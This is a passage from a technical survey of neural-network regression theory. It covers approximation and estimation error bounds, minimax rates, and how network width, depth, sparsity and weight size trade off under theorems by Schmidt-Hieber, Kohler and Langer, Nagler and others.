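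Since much smaller networks classify such images well, the functions they must learn must be far from the worst case, but a rate for a whole class of functions doesn't measure how far. In *Bounding Global and Local Compression Error of Signal Parameterizations*, Nguyen and Fridovich-Keil (2026) consider such rates too coarse for choosing a model size for a particular image or scan. They instead estimate the error by comparing fitted models of neighbouring sizes. If a larger model gives nearly the same reconstruction, and further increases in size help less and less, the smaller model's error is probably small. Their proven bounds are too high by orders of magnitude, but after they calibrate one constant per type of model, the estimates follow the true error closely.

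Theorems that avoid the curse restrict the class of targets or the set of possible inputs. Two such restrictions are especially common.

### Targets composed of functions of few variables

Suppose a target function combines its eight inputs in pairs, then combines the four results in pairs, and finally combines the last two numbers. It consists of seven functions, each with only two inputs. A network can approximate the seven functions separately and pass the results on in the same order.

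If no function changes by more than the largest change in its inputs, the errors from the three stages at most add up, so an error of a at each stage gives a total error of at most 3a. For a total error of 0.1, each of the seven functions needs an accuracy of about 0.033. Leaving out constants, that takes 7 × 30² = 6,300 parameters if the functions are Lipschitz, compared with 10⁸ for a general Lipschitz target with eight inputs. The exponent falls from 8 to 2 because each component function has only two inputs.

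The components have to be reasonably smooth. If the last function behaves like a square root near 0, an error of 0.0001 in its input can become an error of 0.01 in its output, so the network has to approximate the earlier functions more accurately to compensate.

Schmidt-Hieber's regression theorems concern targets of this kind. The network class does not need to be designed around the pairing, because the unneeded weights in a sufficiently large fully connected network can be zero. The approximation theorem holds even if nobody knows which inputs belong together, but it does not establish whether training will find the pairing.

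The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem states that any continuous function of d variables can be built from functions of one variable and addition, using 2d + 1 outer functions that depend on the target. This does not remove the curse of dimensionality, because for some targets the one-variable functions must be much rougher than the target itself. If they were always Lipschitz with a fixed constant, they would have entropy of order 1/ε, and so would the functions built from them, but Lipschitz functions of d variables have entropy of order ε^(−d). *Error bounds for deep ReLU networks using the Kolmogorov–Arnold superposition theorem* therefore uses the decomposition to approximate a restricted class of targets.

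### Data near a low-dimensional surface

The other restriction is that the inputs lie on or near a surface with few dimensions inside a space with very many, so the network has to be accurate only on that surface. For example, photographs of one object have many thousands of pixels but differ in only a few quantities, such as the angle, the distance and the lighting.

Chen and colleagues prove an approximation theorem for inputs that lie exactly on such a surface (a manifold). Let d₀ be its dimension and d the number of coordinates. Their network needs a number of parameters of order

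ε^(−d₀/β) log(1/ε) + d log(1/ε) + d log d,

apart from factors that depend on the surface and the smoothness. The number of coordinates has left the exponent. For a two-dimensional surface in ten dimensions, with β = 2 and ε = 0.01, the main power is 100 instead of 10^10.

The construction covers the surface with patches small enough to be almost flat. One part of the network determines which patch contains the input. Another projects the input onto the plane tangent to the surface there, which gives it d₀ coordinates. A third uses local polynomials, as before, to approximate the target as a function of those coordinates. The projection is a single affine map, so the network's size grows only linearly with the original dimension d, up to a logarithmic factor.

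The constants include the number of patches, which depends on the surface's size and curvature. Real data also contain noise, which moves them off any exact surface. Chen and colleagues cite a result for Lipschitz and rougher targets on a neighbourhood of the surface, whose exponent contains a dimension between d₀ and d. They also cite work that replaces the surface with a more general set of low Minkowski dimension, a measure based on how many small cubes are needed to cover the set. This version only requires the inputs to fill a small part of the space, even if they don't lie on a smooth surface.

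## Choosing the network size that balances the two errors

For squared loss and targets with d inputs and smoothness β, a network with P parameters has an approximation error of order P^(−2β/d). If its depth grows no faster than log n, its estimation error is of order P/n. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess risk is therefore about

P^(−2β/d) + P/n.

As P grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Up to a constant factor, the sum is smallest where the two terms are equal, which happens when P^((2β+d)/d) = n. Solving for P gives

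P = n^(d/(2β+d)), with an error of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

The following values are for β = 2, with every constant set to 1.

| Sample size n | P, 2 inputs | Error scale, 2 inputs | P, 10 inputs | Error scale, 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 22 | 0.0022 | 720 | 0.072 |
| 10⁶ | 100 | 0.0001 | 19,300 | 0.019 |
| 10⁸ | 464 | 0.0000046 | 518,000 | 0.0052 |

The exponent d/(2β+d) is below 1, so the best P grows more slowly than n. When the sample grows from a million examples to a hundred million, the best P grows by a factor of 4.6 with two inputs and 27 with ten. With ten inputs, the number of examples per parameter rises from 14 at the smallest sample size to 193 at the largest. A fixed ratio, such as Baum and Haussler's ten examples per weight, therefore cannot be right at every sample size.

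Rougher targets and targets with more inputs need larger networks, and the error still falls more slowly as examples are added. With 100 inputs and a million examples, the formula gives 588,000 parameters and an error scale of 0.59, which is too large to be useful for a target between 0 and 1.

### What the constants do to the table

Nobody knows the true constants, and they can change these sizes completely. If the two terms are A·P^(−2β/d) and C·P/n, they are equal at

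P = (An/C)^(d/(2β+d)).

For the example network, C is about 1,700 in the least-squares bound with Schmidt-Hieber's explicit constants, which is 72 times the 23.6 nats per parameter. With ten inputs and a million examples, this lowers the best P from 19,300 to about 95. Yarotsky's grid formula has a factor of 51,200 in front of the error for these targets, so the constant A is about 2.6 billion even if each grid point needs only one parameter. Including A as well raises the best P to about 500 million, where the bound on the error is far above 1 and therefore uninformative.

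The formula is more useful for calculating how the best network size changes with the number of examples, because the constants cancel. For β = 2 and ten inputs, the formula gives a best size for a million examples that is about 5.2 times as large as for 100,000.

How much a wrong size increases the error also depends on β and d. With all constants equal to 1, β = 2 and ten inputs, a network ten times larger than the best one has 3.1 times the smallest possible sum of errors, and one ten times smaller has 1.8 times that sum. With two inputs, the factors are 6.7 and 33. The approximation error changes quickly with P when there are few inputs, so using too small a network increases the error much more in that case.

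Petersen and Zech balance the errors for losses such as absolute error, where the approximation error is P^(−β/d) and the bound on the estimation error is √(P/n). These are the square roots of the terms for squared loss, so they are equal at the same P and the best size is of the same order, but the guaranteed error is only n^(−β/(2β+d)). They plot an example with approximation error 1/P, 10,000 examples and all constants equal to 1. The sum is smallest at about 34 parameters, where it is 0.088. They describe networks below the best size as underfitting and those above it as overfitting, but warn that the curve is made of upper bounds and does not prove that larger networks fail.

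### Why no method has a faster rate

Stone proved in 1982 that n^(−2β/(2β+d)) is the minimax rate for noisy regression, so no method can improve on it for every target of smoothness β. This limit exists because noise hides small details of the target.

Divide the input cube into small cubes of side h, and suppose that the target has a bump of height about h^β in each, pointing up or down. If the inputs are spread evenly, each small cube contains about nh^d examples. With noise of variance 1, the average of their labels has a standard error of about 1/√(nh^d). If the bumps are no higher than this, every method misjudges the direction of a fixed share of them, and its squared error is of order h^(2β). The largest h for which this holds is of order n^(−1/(2β+d)), which gives the minimax rate.

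For β = 2, ten inputs and a million examples, h is about 0.37. This gives about 19,300 small cubes with about 52 examples each, and the height of the bumps and the uncertainty of the averages are both about 0.14. The number of cubes equals the best P in the table, so the best network has about one parameter for each detail that can be learned from the data.

### Sparse networks with weights in [−1, 1]

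Schmidt-Hieber proved that least squares over ReLU networks reaches this rate up to logarithms. His networks have weights in [−1, 1], a depth of order log n, and at least about n^(d/(2β+d)) units in each hidden layer. The number of non-zero parameters s must be of order n^(d/(2β+d)) log n. If training comes close enough to the lowest training loss in the class, the excess risk is at most a constant times

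n^(−2β/(2β+d)) log³ n.

The quantity to tune is s, since the width can be much larger than necessary. A width of n is always enough, and choosing the depth requires only upper bounds on β and the number of inputs.

With β = 2, ten inputs and a million examples, s is about 267,000 if its constant is 1. If the network has 91 hidden layers of 20,000 units each, it has 36 billion parameters, nearly all of them zero. Schmidt-Hieber points out that many units in such a network must receive no signal. In this example, at least 1.5 million of the 1.8 million hidden units receive none.

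The logarithmic factor is large at ordinary sample sizes. At n = 10⁶, log³ n is about 2,600, which raises the error scale from 0.019 to 51. Even with a constant of 1, the bound for ten inputs and β = 2 falls below 1 only when n exceeds 10¹⁶. Schmidt-Hieber thinks the logarithms are probably an artefact of the proof.

His theorem also covers targets composed of simpler functions, where the component with the slowest rate determines the overall rate. In the earlier example, eight inputs are combined in pairs, so each component has two inputs. With β = 2 throughout, the rate is n^(−2/3) instead of n^(−1/3), and at a million examples the error scale falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. A rough function late in the chain reduces the effective smoothness of every function before it. If the last function behaves like a fourth root, an inner function of smoothness 2 has an effective smoothness of 0.5.

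Some methods cannot benefit from such structure. Schmidt-Hieber considers targets that apply an unknown Lipschitz function to the sum of the inputs, and compares networks with wavelet series, which add up localised waves of fixed shapes. With ten inputs, the error of a wavelet series is at least of order n^(−1/6) for the worst such target, while networks reach order n^(−2/3) up to logarithmic factors. For a million examples, n^(−1/6) is 0.1 and n^(−2/3) is 0.0001.

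*Correction to "Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function"* (Schmidt-Hieber and Vu, 2023) changed the theorem's condition on depth. The original proof used one grid size and one level of accuracy for all the component functions, but each component needs its own. For a single function with smoothness β and d inputs, the correction multiplies the minimum number of hidden layers by (β+d)/(2β+d). With ten inputs, β = 2 and a million examples, the minimum falls from about 106 to about 91. The minimum can instead rise for compositions with a rough later step. In the fourth-root example, if the inner function has one input, its part of the minimum depth increases by half.

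The correction also states that the theorem's constants depend on the constants hidden in its conditions on depth, width and sparsity. It fixes several smaller errors, including missing factors of F (the limit on the outputs) in the proof of the oracle inequality, and leaves the rate unchanged.

### Fully connected networks and wasted parameters

Standard training does not produce a network in which nearly all the weights are exactly zero. Farrell, Liang and Misra (2019), in *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference*, therefore studied fully connected ReLU networks with no limit on the size of the weights. They used the VC-type bounds of Bartlett and colleagues, which give an estimation error of order PL/n up to logarithms. With depth of order log n and width of order n^(d/(2(β+d))) log² n, they obtained an excess risk of order

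n^(−β/(β+d)) log⁸ n.

The exponent equals the minimax exponent for a target with half the smoothness. With a million examples and β = 2, ignoring logarithmic factors, the error scale is 0.001 instead of the minimax 0.0001 for two input variables, and 0.1 instead of 0.019 for ten.

The loss comes from placing Yarotsky's network inside a fully connected one, which leaves almost all the connections at zero. Ignoring logarithmic factors, his network needs about ε^(−d/β) units for accuracy ε. A layer wide enough to hold them has about ε^(−2d/β) incoming connections, and the estimation bound includes all of them. The squared approximation error therefore falls only as P^(−β/d), where P is the full parameter count. Setting this equal to P/n gives P = n^(d/(β+d)) and the slower rate. For ten inputs, β = 2 and a million examples, this gives about 100,000 parameters, of which the construction uses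 about 316.

Farrell and colleagues also showed that Yarotsky's original, sparsely connected architecture reaches the minimax rate up to a factor of log⁴ n. They regarded this result as mainly theoretical because the architecture is artificial. They also noted that a better approximation theorem for fully connected networks would improve their rate without changing the rest of the proof.

The slower rate was enough for Farrell and colleagues, who wanted to estimate quantities such as the average effect of a treatment. These estimates require the network's squared error to fall faster than n^(−1/2). The slower rate achieves this when β is greater than d, while the minimax rate needs only β greater than d/2. Both conditions are demanding. Farrell and colleagues applied their method to a mail-order campaign with about 300,000 consumers and 150 variables, and found that networks did at least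 as well as the best methods previously tried on the data. With 150 inputs and β = 2, even the minimax error scale would be 0.72 at that sample size, so smoothness of this order cannot by itself explain the result.

### Full connection without the loss

Kohler and Langer (2019) proved the better approximation theorem in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression*. They showed that fully connected ReLU networks reach the minimax rate up to a factor of log⁶ n, and extended the result to compositions of functions of few variables.

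Their wide design stores information about the target in the connections that Farrell and colleagues left at zero. The network first finds which of M^d large cubes contains the input, and then which of the M^d smaller cubes inside it, so there are M^(2d) small cubes in total. If each layer has about M^d units, there are about M^(2d) connections between two adjacent layers, enough to give each value that the network needs on a small cube its own weight. With two inputs and M = 10, about 100 units per layer are enough for 10,000 small cubes, ignoring constants. The remaining layers use the stored values to compute a local Taylor polynomial.

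The small cubes have sides of order M^(−2), so the approximation error before squaring is of order M^(−2β). P is of order M^(2d) up to logarithms, so the squared error is again P^(−2β/d) and the original balance applies.

Kohler and Langer's other design keeps the width fixed and increases the depth. For ten inputs, β = 2 and a million examples, the two designs have the following sizes, up to constants.

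| Design | Width | Hidden layers | Parameters P | P × depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 139 | 14 | 270,000 | 3.7 million |
| Deep | fixed | 1,900 | 1,900 | 3.7 million |

The deep network has far fewer parameters but many more layers. The VC dimension depends on the product of parameter count and depth, so the estimation error is about the same. The rule P = n^(d/(2β+d)) therefore applies only when depth grows slowly.

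The constants are again very large. For β = 2, the wide construction needs at least 6,144·M² units per layer with two inputs, and about 144 million·M^10 with ten inputs. M must be at least 2, so the narrowest network with two inputs has 24,576 units per layer. Kohler and Langer did not try to reduce these numbers.

The table below compares the main results for targets of smoothness β. Its numerical column leaves out constants and logarithms and uses n = 10⁶, d = 10 and β = 2.

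| Theorem | Networks | Weights | Error, in order | Error scale | Logarithmic factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt-Hieber | Sparse | In [−1, 1] | n^(−2β/(2β+d)) | 0.019 | log³ n |
| Farrell and colleagues | Fully connected | Unlimited | n^(−β/(β+d)) | 0.1 | log⁸ n |
| Kohler and Langer | Fully connected | Unlimited | n^(−2β/(2β+d)) | 0.019 | log⁶ n |

Fully connected networks with bounded weights can also come close to the minimax rate. For β up to 1, Li and colleagues combine a covering bound with an approximation theorem that Fan and Gu proved in 2024 for ReLU networks with 12 + 2d hidden layers. The resulting error is of order (log n/n)^(2β/(2β+d)). They bound the weights by n^(2d/(2β+d)), which is 10¹⁰ for ten inputs, β = 1 and a million examples. The theorem also requires a width of at least 34d·3^d, or about 20 million units for ten inputs.

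### Choosing the size without knowing β

In all these theorems, the recommended network size, or number of non-zero parameters, depends on β, which is unknown in practice. With ten inputs and a million examples, the recommended P is 100,000 for β = 1, 19,300 for β = 2 and about 2,150 for β = 4. If the true β is 2 and all constants are 1, the sum of the two errors is 0.035 at the best size. Assuming β = 1 raises the sum to 0.11 because the network is too large, and assuming β = 4 raises it to 0.049 because the network is too small.

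#### Validation

Kohler and Langer recommend splitting the sample, for example into halves, training networks of several widths and depths on the first part, and keeping the network with the lowest average loss on the second. The trained networks do not depend on the second part, so the bound for a finite list of functions applies to them, however many parameters each one has.

*Resolvable Fourier Degree and Minimax Estimation on the Boolean Hypercube* (2026) contains a precise version for squared loss. Suppose that there are K candidates, that they and the target take values in [0, 1], and that the noise has light tails with variance parameter σ². If m examples are reserved for validation, the expected excess risk of the selected candidate is at most

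2 × (lowest excess risk among the candidates) + C(σ² + 1)(1 + log K)/m,

where C is a fixed constant. The second term falls like 1/m rather than 1/√m, thanks to the same link between variance and mean as in the least-squares bound.

A short list of candidates is enough, because doubling the number of parameters from 2 up to about a million gives 20 sizes, one of which is within a factor of two of the best. With 500,000 validation examples and σ = 1, the second term is about 0.000016 times C. For β = 2, training on half the data also multiplies the error scale by 1.22 with ten inputs, or 1.59 with two. These factors are constant, so if each candidate satisfies the conditions of one of the regression theorems, validation preserves that theorem's rate even when β is unknown.

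The inequality applies to any networks that training produces, even if their training loss is far from the lowest possible. Validation also gives much tighter guarantees than the bounds for a whole class. For 20 trained networks, a loss between 0 and 1 and 10,000 validation examples, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound guarantee with 95% probability that validation loss and expected loss differ by at most 0.018 for all of them. The covering bound needed 10.7 million examples to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 for the example network.

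This guarantee concerns the error of the selected network, so the selected P may still be far from n^(d/(2β+d)). It also does not cover candidates designed after looking at the validation losses.

#### A penalty on size

Another approach trains one large network and adds a penalty of λ for each non-zero parameter to the training loss. The penalised loss of a network with s non-zero parameters is then about s^(−2β/d) + λs. If λ is of order 1/n up to logarithms, the s that minimises this loss is close to the best size for every β, even though λ does not depend on β. Schmidt-Hieber suggested that such a penalty might work but did not prove it.

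Ohn and Kim (2020), in *Nonconvex Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks and its Optimality*, proved it for a continuous version of the penalty. A parameter of size |w| costs λ|w|/τ if |w| is below a small threshold τ, and λ otherwise. With depth of order log n, width of order n and a fixed weight bound, the network that minimises the penalised loss has an excess risk of order

n^(−2β/(2β+d)) log⁶ n

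for every β, with the same λ and τ throughout.

The theorem's values of λ and τ are unsuitable for direct use. Ohn and Kim take λ of order log⁵ n/n, which is about 0.5 for a million examples if the constant is 1. The penalty for a single non-zero parameter would then exceed the largest possible loss from always predicting 0.5 when labels lie between 0 and 1. The threshold τ must be smaller than about 10^(−83) if the constant in its exponent is also 1, far below the smallest positive number that a 32-bit format can represent. In practice one would have to tune λ, probably with validation data.

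The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest penalised loss over a very large class. Ohn and Kim's training algorithm guarantees only that the penalised loss never increases, so it may stop at a poor solution. Validation avoids this assumption but keeps part of the data out of training.

*A PAC-Bayes oracle inequality for sparse neural networks* (2022) proves an adaptive version of Schmidt-Hieber's bound, using a probability distribution over networks instead of a single minimiser. *Adaptive deep learning for nonlinear time series models* (2022) considers dependent observations and shows that least squares requires knowing the target's smoothness, but adding a sparsity penalty removes this requirement.

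*A general framework for deep learning* (Kengne and Wade, 2025) treats independent and dependent data together by replacing n with an effective sample size. For one common type of dependence, which fades exponentially with time, the effective sample size is n/(log n)², so a million observations count as about 5,200. The threshold τ comes from the same amplification factor as the covering bound, and is small enough that setting every weight below it to zero hardly changes the output. The penalty does not depend on the smoothness β, but the corollary for smooth targets uses β to set the width and the weight bound. The general inequality allows any width and weight bound up to fixed powers of the effective sample size, so one can also choose larger values without knowing β.

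## Trading width, depth and weight size against one another

The rule P = n^(d/(2β+d)) assumes that depth grows slowly with the sample size. If networks can also be much deeper or have much larger weights, very different shapes can have error bounds of the same order.

### Very deep networks of fixed width

Suppose that the width stays fixed and only the depth grows. The entropy then grows like L², but the squared approximation error for Lipschitz targets falls like L^(−4/d). The estimation and approximation errors balance when

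L^(−4/d) = L²/n, which gives L = n^(d/(2d+4)) and an error of order n^(−2/(d+2)).

This is the minimax rate for β = 1, so the rapid fall in approximation error offsets the extra entropy. If each parameter stored only one value of the target, the squared approximation error would fall like L^(−2/d), which is too slow to offset it. With one input, balancing the error against the entropy term would then give a rate of n^(−1/2) instead of n^(−2/3). For a million examples, n^(−1/2) is 0.001 and n^(−2/3) is 0.0001.

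Ou and Bölcskei prove the full result for Lipschitz targets with one input and values between −1 and 1. Their networks have a fixed width, weights in [−1, 1], outputs clipped to [−1, 1] and a depth of order n^(1/6), where n is the number of training examples, so the depth doubles when n grows 64-fold. Some network in this class comes within n^(−1/3)/4 of the target, and the entropy at the required accuracy is at most a constant times n^(1/3). The network with the lowest training loss therefore has an expected excess risk of order n^(−2/3).

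No power of log n remains in this bound. For a fixed width, the entropy is of order

L ( L log(W+1) + log(1/ε) ),

and ε is a power of 1/n. The second term in the brackets is therefore of order log n, but the first is of order n^(1/6), which grows faster and absorbs it. Kohler and Langer's theorem has an extra factor of log⁶ n, which is about 7 million for a million examples. Their networks may have weights of any size, so they have to use VC-type bounds. Ou and Bölcskei can use the smaller covering bound because their approximating networks need no weight above 1.

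The constants are still large. The proof uses a width of at least 61 and, for a million examples, a depth of at least 1,220. A fully connected network of that size has about 4.6 million parameters, even though the target has only one input.

### Different shapes with the same entropy

A result of Yang and Barron explains why this balance works. They showed that the smallest achievable squared error κ² satisfies

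κ² = (entropy of the targets at accuracy κ) / n.

For targets of smoothness β, the entropy is of order κ^(−d/β). Solving for κ² gives the minimax rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)), and the entropy of the targets at that accuracy is of order

Q = n^(d/(2β+d)).

A class of bounded functions reaches the minimax rate if it approximates every target to within about κ and has entropy of order Q. Any combination of width, depth and weight size that meets these two conditions therefore reaches the rate. Ou and Bölcskei point out that the functions need not even be neural networks. For Lipschitz targets with ten inputs and a million examples, Q is 100,000.

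Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that ReLU networks with weights in [−1, 1] can spend this budget on any mix of width and depth. For every β and d, networks with width of order W and depth of order L approximate every target to within a constant times

(W²L² log W)^(−β/d).

ReLU networks of that size cannot improve on this order, even if their weights may grow as a power of the width. Earlier constructions reached this order only in two cases: for β up to 1 with weights that grow exponentially with depth, and for Lipschitz targets with one input. Any pair (W, L) for which W²L² log W is of order Q gives the minimax rate without logarithmic factors, for Gaussian noise and any distribution of inputs.

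With Q = 100,000 and every constant set to 1, the following shapes satisfy this condition.

| Depth L | Width W | W²L |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 6,700 |
| 21 | 10 | 2,100 |
| 50 | 5 | 1,250 |

The deepest network has less than a fifth as many parameters as the shallowest. The estimation error depends on the product of parameter count and depth, as it does for Kohler and Langer's two designs, but here that product is also multiplied by log W.

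The main difficulty in the proof is storing the Taylor coefficients of smooth targets. The network has to store one for each small cube, and at the optimal size it has room for only about one digit per coefficient. Earlier constructions stored each coefficient separately, which takes many digits. Nagler stores higher-order differences instead. For example, if x² is sampled from 0 to 1 at steps of 0.01 and measured in units of 0.0001, the values run up to 10,000 and the increases between neighbours run up to 199, but each increase is exactly 2 larger than the one before. Repeated addition can then rebuild all the values from one small number per point. The up and down steps stored for Lipschitz targets are the simplest case.

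If the weights of a ReLU network grow exponentially with depth, the entropy at fixed width grows like L³ instead of L², but the approximation error does not improve. For a Lipschitz target with one input, the covering bound would then give a rate of n^(−4/7), or 0.00037 for a million examples instead of 0.0001. VC-type bounds avoid this loss but reintroduce logarithmic factors.

### Larger weights in place of width

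At fixed depth, doubling the width roughly quadruples the entropy, whereas squaring the weight bound B only doubles log B. Larger weights could therefore replace extra width with a smaller increase in entropy, if they improved the approximation enough.

With ReLU, larger weights cannot replace width. For a network with one input, width and depth limit the number of straight pieces in the output, whatever the weights. For example, one hidden layer of 10 units gives at most 11 pieces. If the target is a zigzag with 100 teeth, the output is straight across most of the teeth, so the network misses them. Li and colleagues cite a theorem of Yarotsky which implies that, for a fixed architecture with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations, the number of oscillations along a line has a limit that does not depend on the weights. Some targets therefore leave an error that no choice of weights can remove.

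Li and colleagues avoid this limit with a specially built activation function. It equals 2^t − 1 for negative t. For positive t, it is a triangular wave with period 2 that rises from 0 to 1 and back. Multiplying the input by 1,000 produces 1,000 times as many oscillations without adding a unit. The function never increases the distance between two numbers, so the covering bound still applies.

For β up to 1, they prove that the best error at a fixed depth is of order

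(W² log(eWB))^(−β/d),

where e is the base of natural logarithms and W is at least 2d + 3. The error here is an average over the input cube, because the network may be badly wrong in thin strips at the edges of grid cells. They also prove a lower bound of the same order for every Lipschitz activation function. No such function can therefore make better use of large weights at fixed depth, apart from constants.

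The regression theorem uses networks with 23 hidden layers. They reach the minimax rate, again without logarithmic factors, whenever W² log(eWB) is of order Q. The theorem assumes that the input distribution has a bounded density, so that few inputs fall in the thin strips. For Q = 100,000 and constants of 1, the following pairs of W and B lie on the curve W² log(eWB) = Q.

| Width W | Weight bound B |
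|---|---|
| 131 | 1 |
| 100 | 81 |
| 60 | 7 × 10⁹ |
| 23 | 10⁸⁰ |

At one end of the curve, the weights stay in [−1, 1] and the width grows like √(Q/log n). At the other end, the width stays at 2d + 3, which is 23 for ten inputs, and all additional capacity comes from larger weights, so log B has to grow in proportion to Q. With a hundred million examples instead of a million, B would have more than 3,800 digits.

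In one construction at this end, a network with six hidden layers and at most 8d + 27 non-zero parameters can reach any accuracy, where d is the number of inputs (at most 107 parameters for ten inputs). As in bit extraction, the first layers locate the input's grid cell, and the later layers retrieve the value for that cell from the digits of the weights.

In a simpler version with four hidden layers, a single unit retrieves the stored values. Each cell sends a different number to this unit, and a suitable large weight makes the wave pass close to all the values at once. The theorem's limit on the weights rises very quickly with the number of values. For ten values and an accuracy of 0.1, it is about 6 × 10⁴¹, which is more than the largest number a 32-bit format can represent.

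Such weights make training doubtful even if the computer can store enough digits. The output rises and falls so often that a tiny change in a weight can give an unrelated prediction. The gradient, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights, is then informative only for extremely small changes. Li and colleagues do not claim that any algorithm can find the required network efficiently. They cite a related activation with a trainable wave frequency that performed competitively on industrial fault-diagnosis benchmarks. That result supports using oscillating activations, but the fixed-width end of the curve needs frequencies far beyond the range of standard number formats.

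Learning with this activation also requires the weight bound. Without it, even a network with one hidden unit has infinite VC dimension, unlike a ReLU network of fixed size.

### Smooth activations at constant depth

Common smooth activation functions can make great depth unnecessary. Liu and colleagues prove that a depth of 7 is enough for every smoothness β with activations such as GELU, SiLU and tanh. The width is of order √Q, the weight bound is a power of n, and the excess risk is of order

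n^(−2β/(2β+d)) log n.

For a Lipschitz target with ten inputs and a million examples, this gives a width of 316, about 500,000 parameters and weights up to 10³⁰, with all constants set to 1. The same rate holds if the limit applies to the Euclidean norm of the weights instead of to each weight. This is closer to the common practice of weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights during training.

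No single depth works in this way for ReLU networks. Liu and colleagues show that with one input and depth L, the error for the worst target is at least of order

(W log W)^(−2 min(L−1, β)).

With four affine maps, smoothness beyond β = 3 therefore does not make the error fall faster with width, apart from logarithmic factors. (The earlier limit of 6, for one input and the same depth, applied to sparsely connected networks, whose error falls more slowly with the number of units.) The limit at β = 3 agrees with Nagler's theorem, in which the depth includes a factor that depends on β. For each β, some fixed depth is enough for ReLU networks, but smoother targets need more layers.

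A small experiment is consistent with this. Liu and colleagues generated a smooth random target and trained two-layer networks on samples of different sizes, tuning the learning rate and weight penalty for each activation. The error, averaged over five runs, fell faster with sample size for the smooth activations tanh and GELU than for ReLU. But the theorem requires more than two layers, and the networks with smooth activations may simply have been easier to train.

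### Depth that grows with the sample

In some models, such as iterative equation solvers, the type of layer is given and the only choice is how many times to repeat it. Sonoda, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why and When Deep is Better than Shallow*, work out how the best number of layers depends on the sample size when the width and type of layer stay fixed.

They consider bounded losses that change at most in proportion to the prediction, so the estimation error involves a square root. Suppose that the approximation error with k hidden layers falls like k^(−b), and that the estimation error is at most of order √(k^γ/n). The two are equal when

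k = n^(1/(2b+γ)).

Ignoring logarithms, layers with a fixed number of parameters and bounded signals have γ = 1 if they never increase distances and γ = 2 if they can. Very deep ReLU networks have b = 2 for Lipschitz targets with one input, so with γ = 2 the formula gives a depth of n^(1/6), as in the theorem of Ou and Bölcskei.

If the approximation error falls exponentially with depth, far fewer layers are needed. Suppose the error at depth k is (3/4)^k and the entropy grows only like log k. The best depth is then about 24 layers for a million examples and 32 for a hundred million.

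If every layer shrinks distances, adding layers beyond the best depth does not worsen the bound, so that depth is only a minimum. This is because later layers erase the differences that earlier layers created. Sonoda and colleagues illustrate this with networks built from two maps on [0, 1], x/4 and (x + 3)/4. Four layers shrink any initial difference by a factor of 256, so at a resolution of 0.01 the number of distinguishable networks stops growing after four layers. With two maps that can stretch distances by a factor of 20, the number roughly doubles with each layer. Ordinary training does not ensure that layers shrink distances. The analysis also compares deep networks only with shallower ones made of the same layers, so it does not show whether a wide or a deep network is better for the same number of parameters.

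The recommended shape also depends on the type of target. *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks* (Ma and Yang, 2026) studies functions whose Fourier transforms give little weight to high frequencies. Sparse ReLU networks with bounded weights and depth of order log² n learn these functions from n examples at the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors. This rate is faster than n^(−1/2) for any number of inputs. With ten inputs, a smoothness index of 2 and a million examples, the error scale is 0.0003, and the width is about 316 if its constant is 1 and logarithms are ignored. It is unknown whether much deeper networks could approximate these functions with fewer parameters.

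### Architectures that reach the same rate

All the networks in the table reach the rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)), apart from the logarithmic factor in the last column. Sizes are given as orders of magnitude, except where the depth is a fixed number.

| Theorem | Activation | Depth | Width | Weights | Logarithmic factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt-Hieber, sparse networks | ReLU | log n | at least Q | in [−1, 1] | log³ n |
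| Kohler and Langer, wide design | ReLU | log n | √Q | unlimited | log⁶ n |
| Ou and Bölcskei, d = β = 1 | ReLU | n^(1/6) | fixed | in [−1, 1] | none |
| Nagler | ReLU | any L | W²L² log W = Q | in [−1, 1] | none |
| Li and colleagues, β ≤ 1, small weights | Triangular wave | 24 | √(Q/log n) | in [−1, 1] | none |
| Li and colleagues, β ≤ 1, fixed width | Triangular wave | 24 | 2d + 3 | exponential in Q | none |
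| Liu and colleagues | Smooth | 7 | √Q | power of n | log n |

Neither the rate nor the constants in the proofs can be used to choose between these designs. Nagler shows that the constants in the approximation theorem grow at most polynomially with the number of inputs d, which rules out factors such as 3^d but does not give usable network sizes.

The trade-off between width, depth and weight size is also only partly understood. For their triangular activation, Li and colleagues conjecture an error of order (W²L² log(eWB))^(−β/d), which would cover all three quantities, but they prove it only for fixed depth. For GELU and similar activations, Liu and colleagues leave open what accuracy is possible with a given width and weight bound. It is also unknown whether very large weights help ReLU networks whose depth grows faster than any power of their width.

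For the triangular activation, the rate still holds if the final training loss is within order n^(−2β/(2β+d)) of the lowest in the class. This tolerance is about 0.1 for the Lipschitz target with ten inputs and a million examples. None of the theorems establishes which of these network shapes a practical algorithm can train to that accuracy.

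## Complexity terms that do not count every parameter

The counting bound becomes vacuous when a network has more parameters than training examples. For the example network, the bound on the gap falls below 1, the largest possible loss, only above about 107,100 examples, or 12 per parameter. Image classifiers often have 30 or more parameters per example. For a network with 1.65 million parameters and 50,000 training images, the bound on the gap between the error rate on new images and the training error is 3.4, even at one bit per parameter instead of the example network's 34.

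### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that better counting cannot fix this. They trained standard networks on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained again with the same settings. The results below are for training without weight decay or data augmentation.

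| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

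Inception has a generalisation gap of 0.90 when trained on random labels and 0.14 when trained on true labels. A bound that depends only on the class of networks and the sample size has the same value in both cases, so it cannot be much below 0.90 even for true labels. Limiting the weights to an interval does not change this if the interval contains the weights from both runs.

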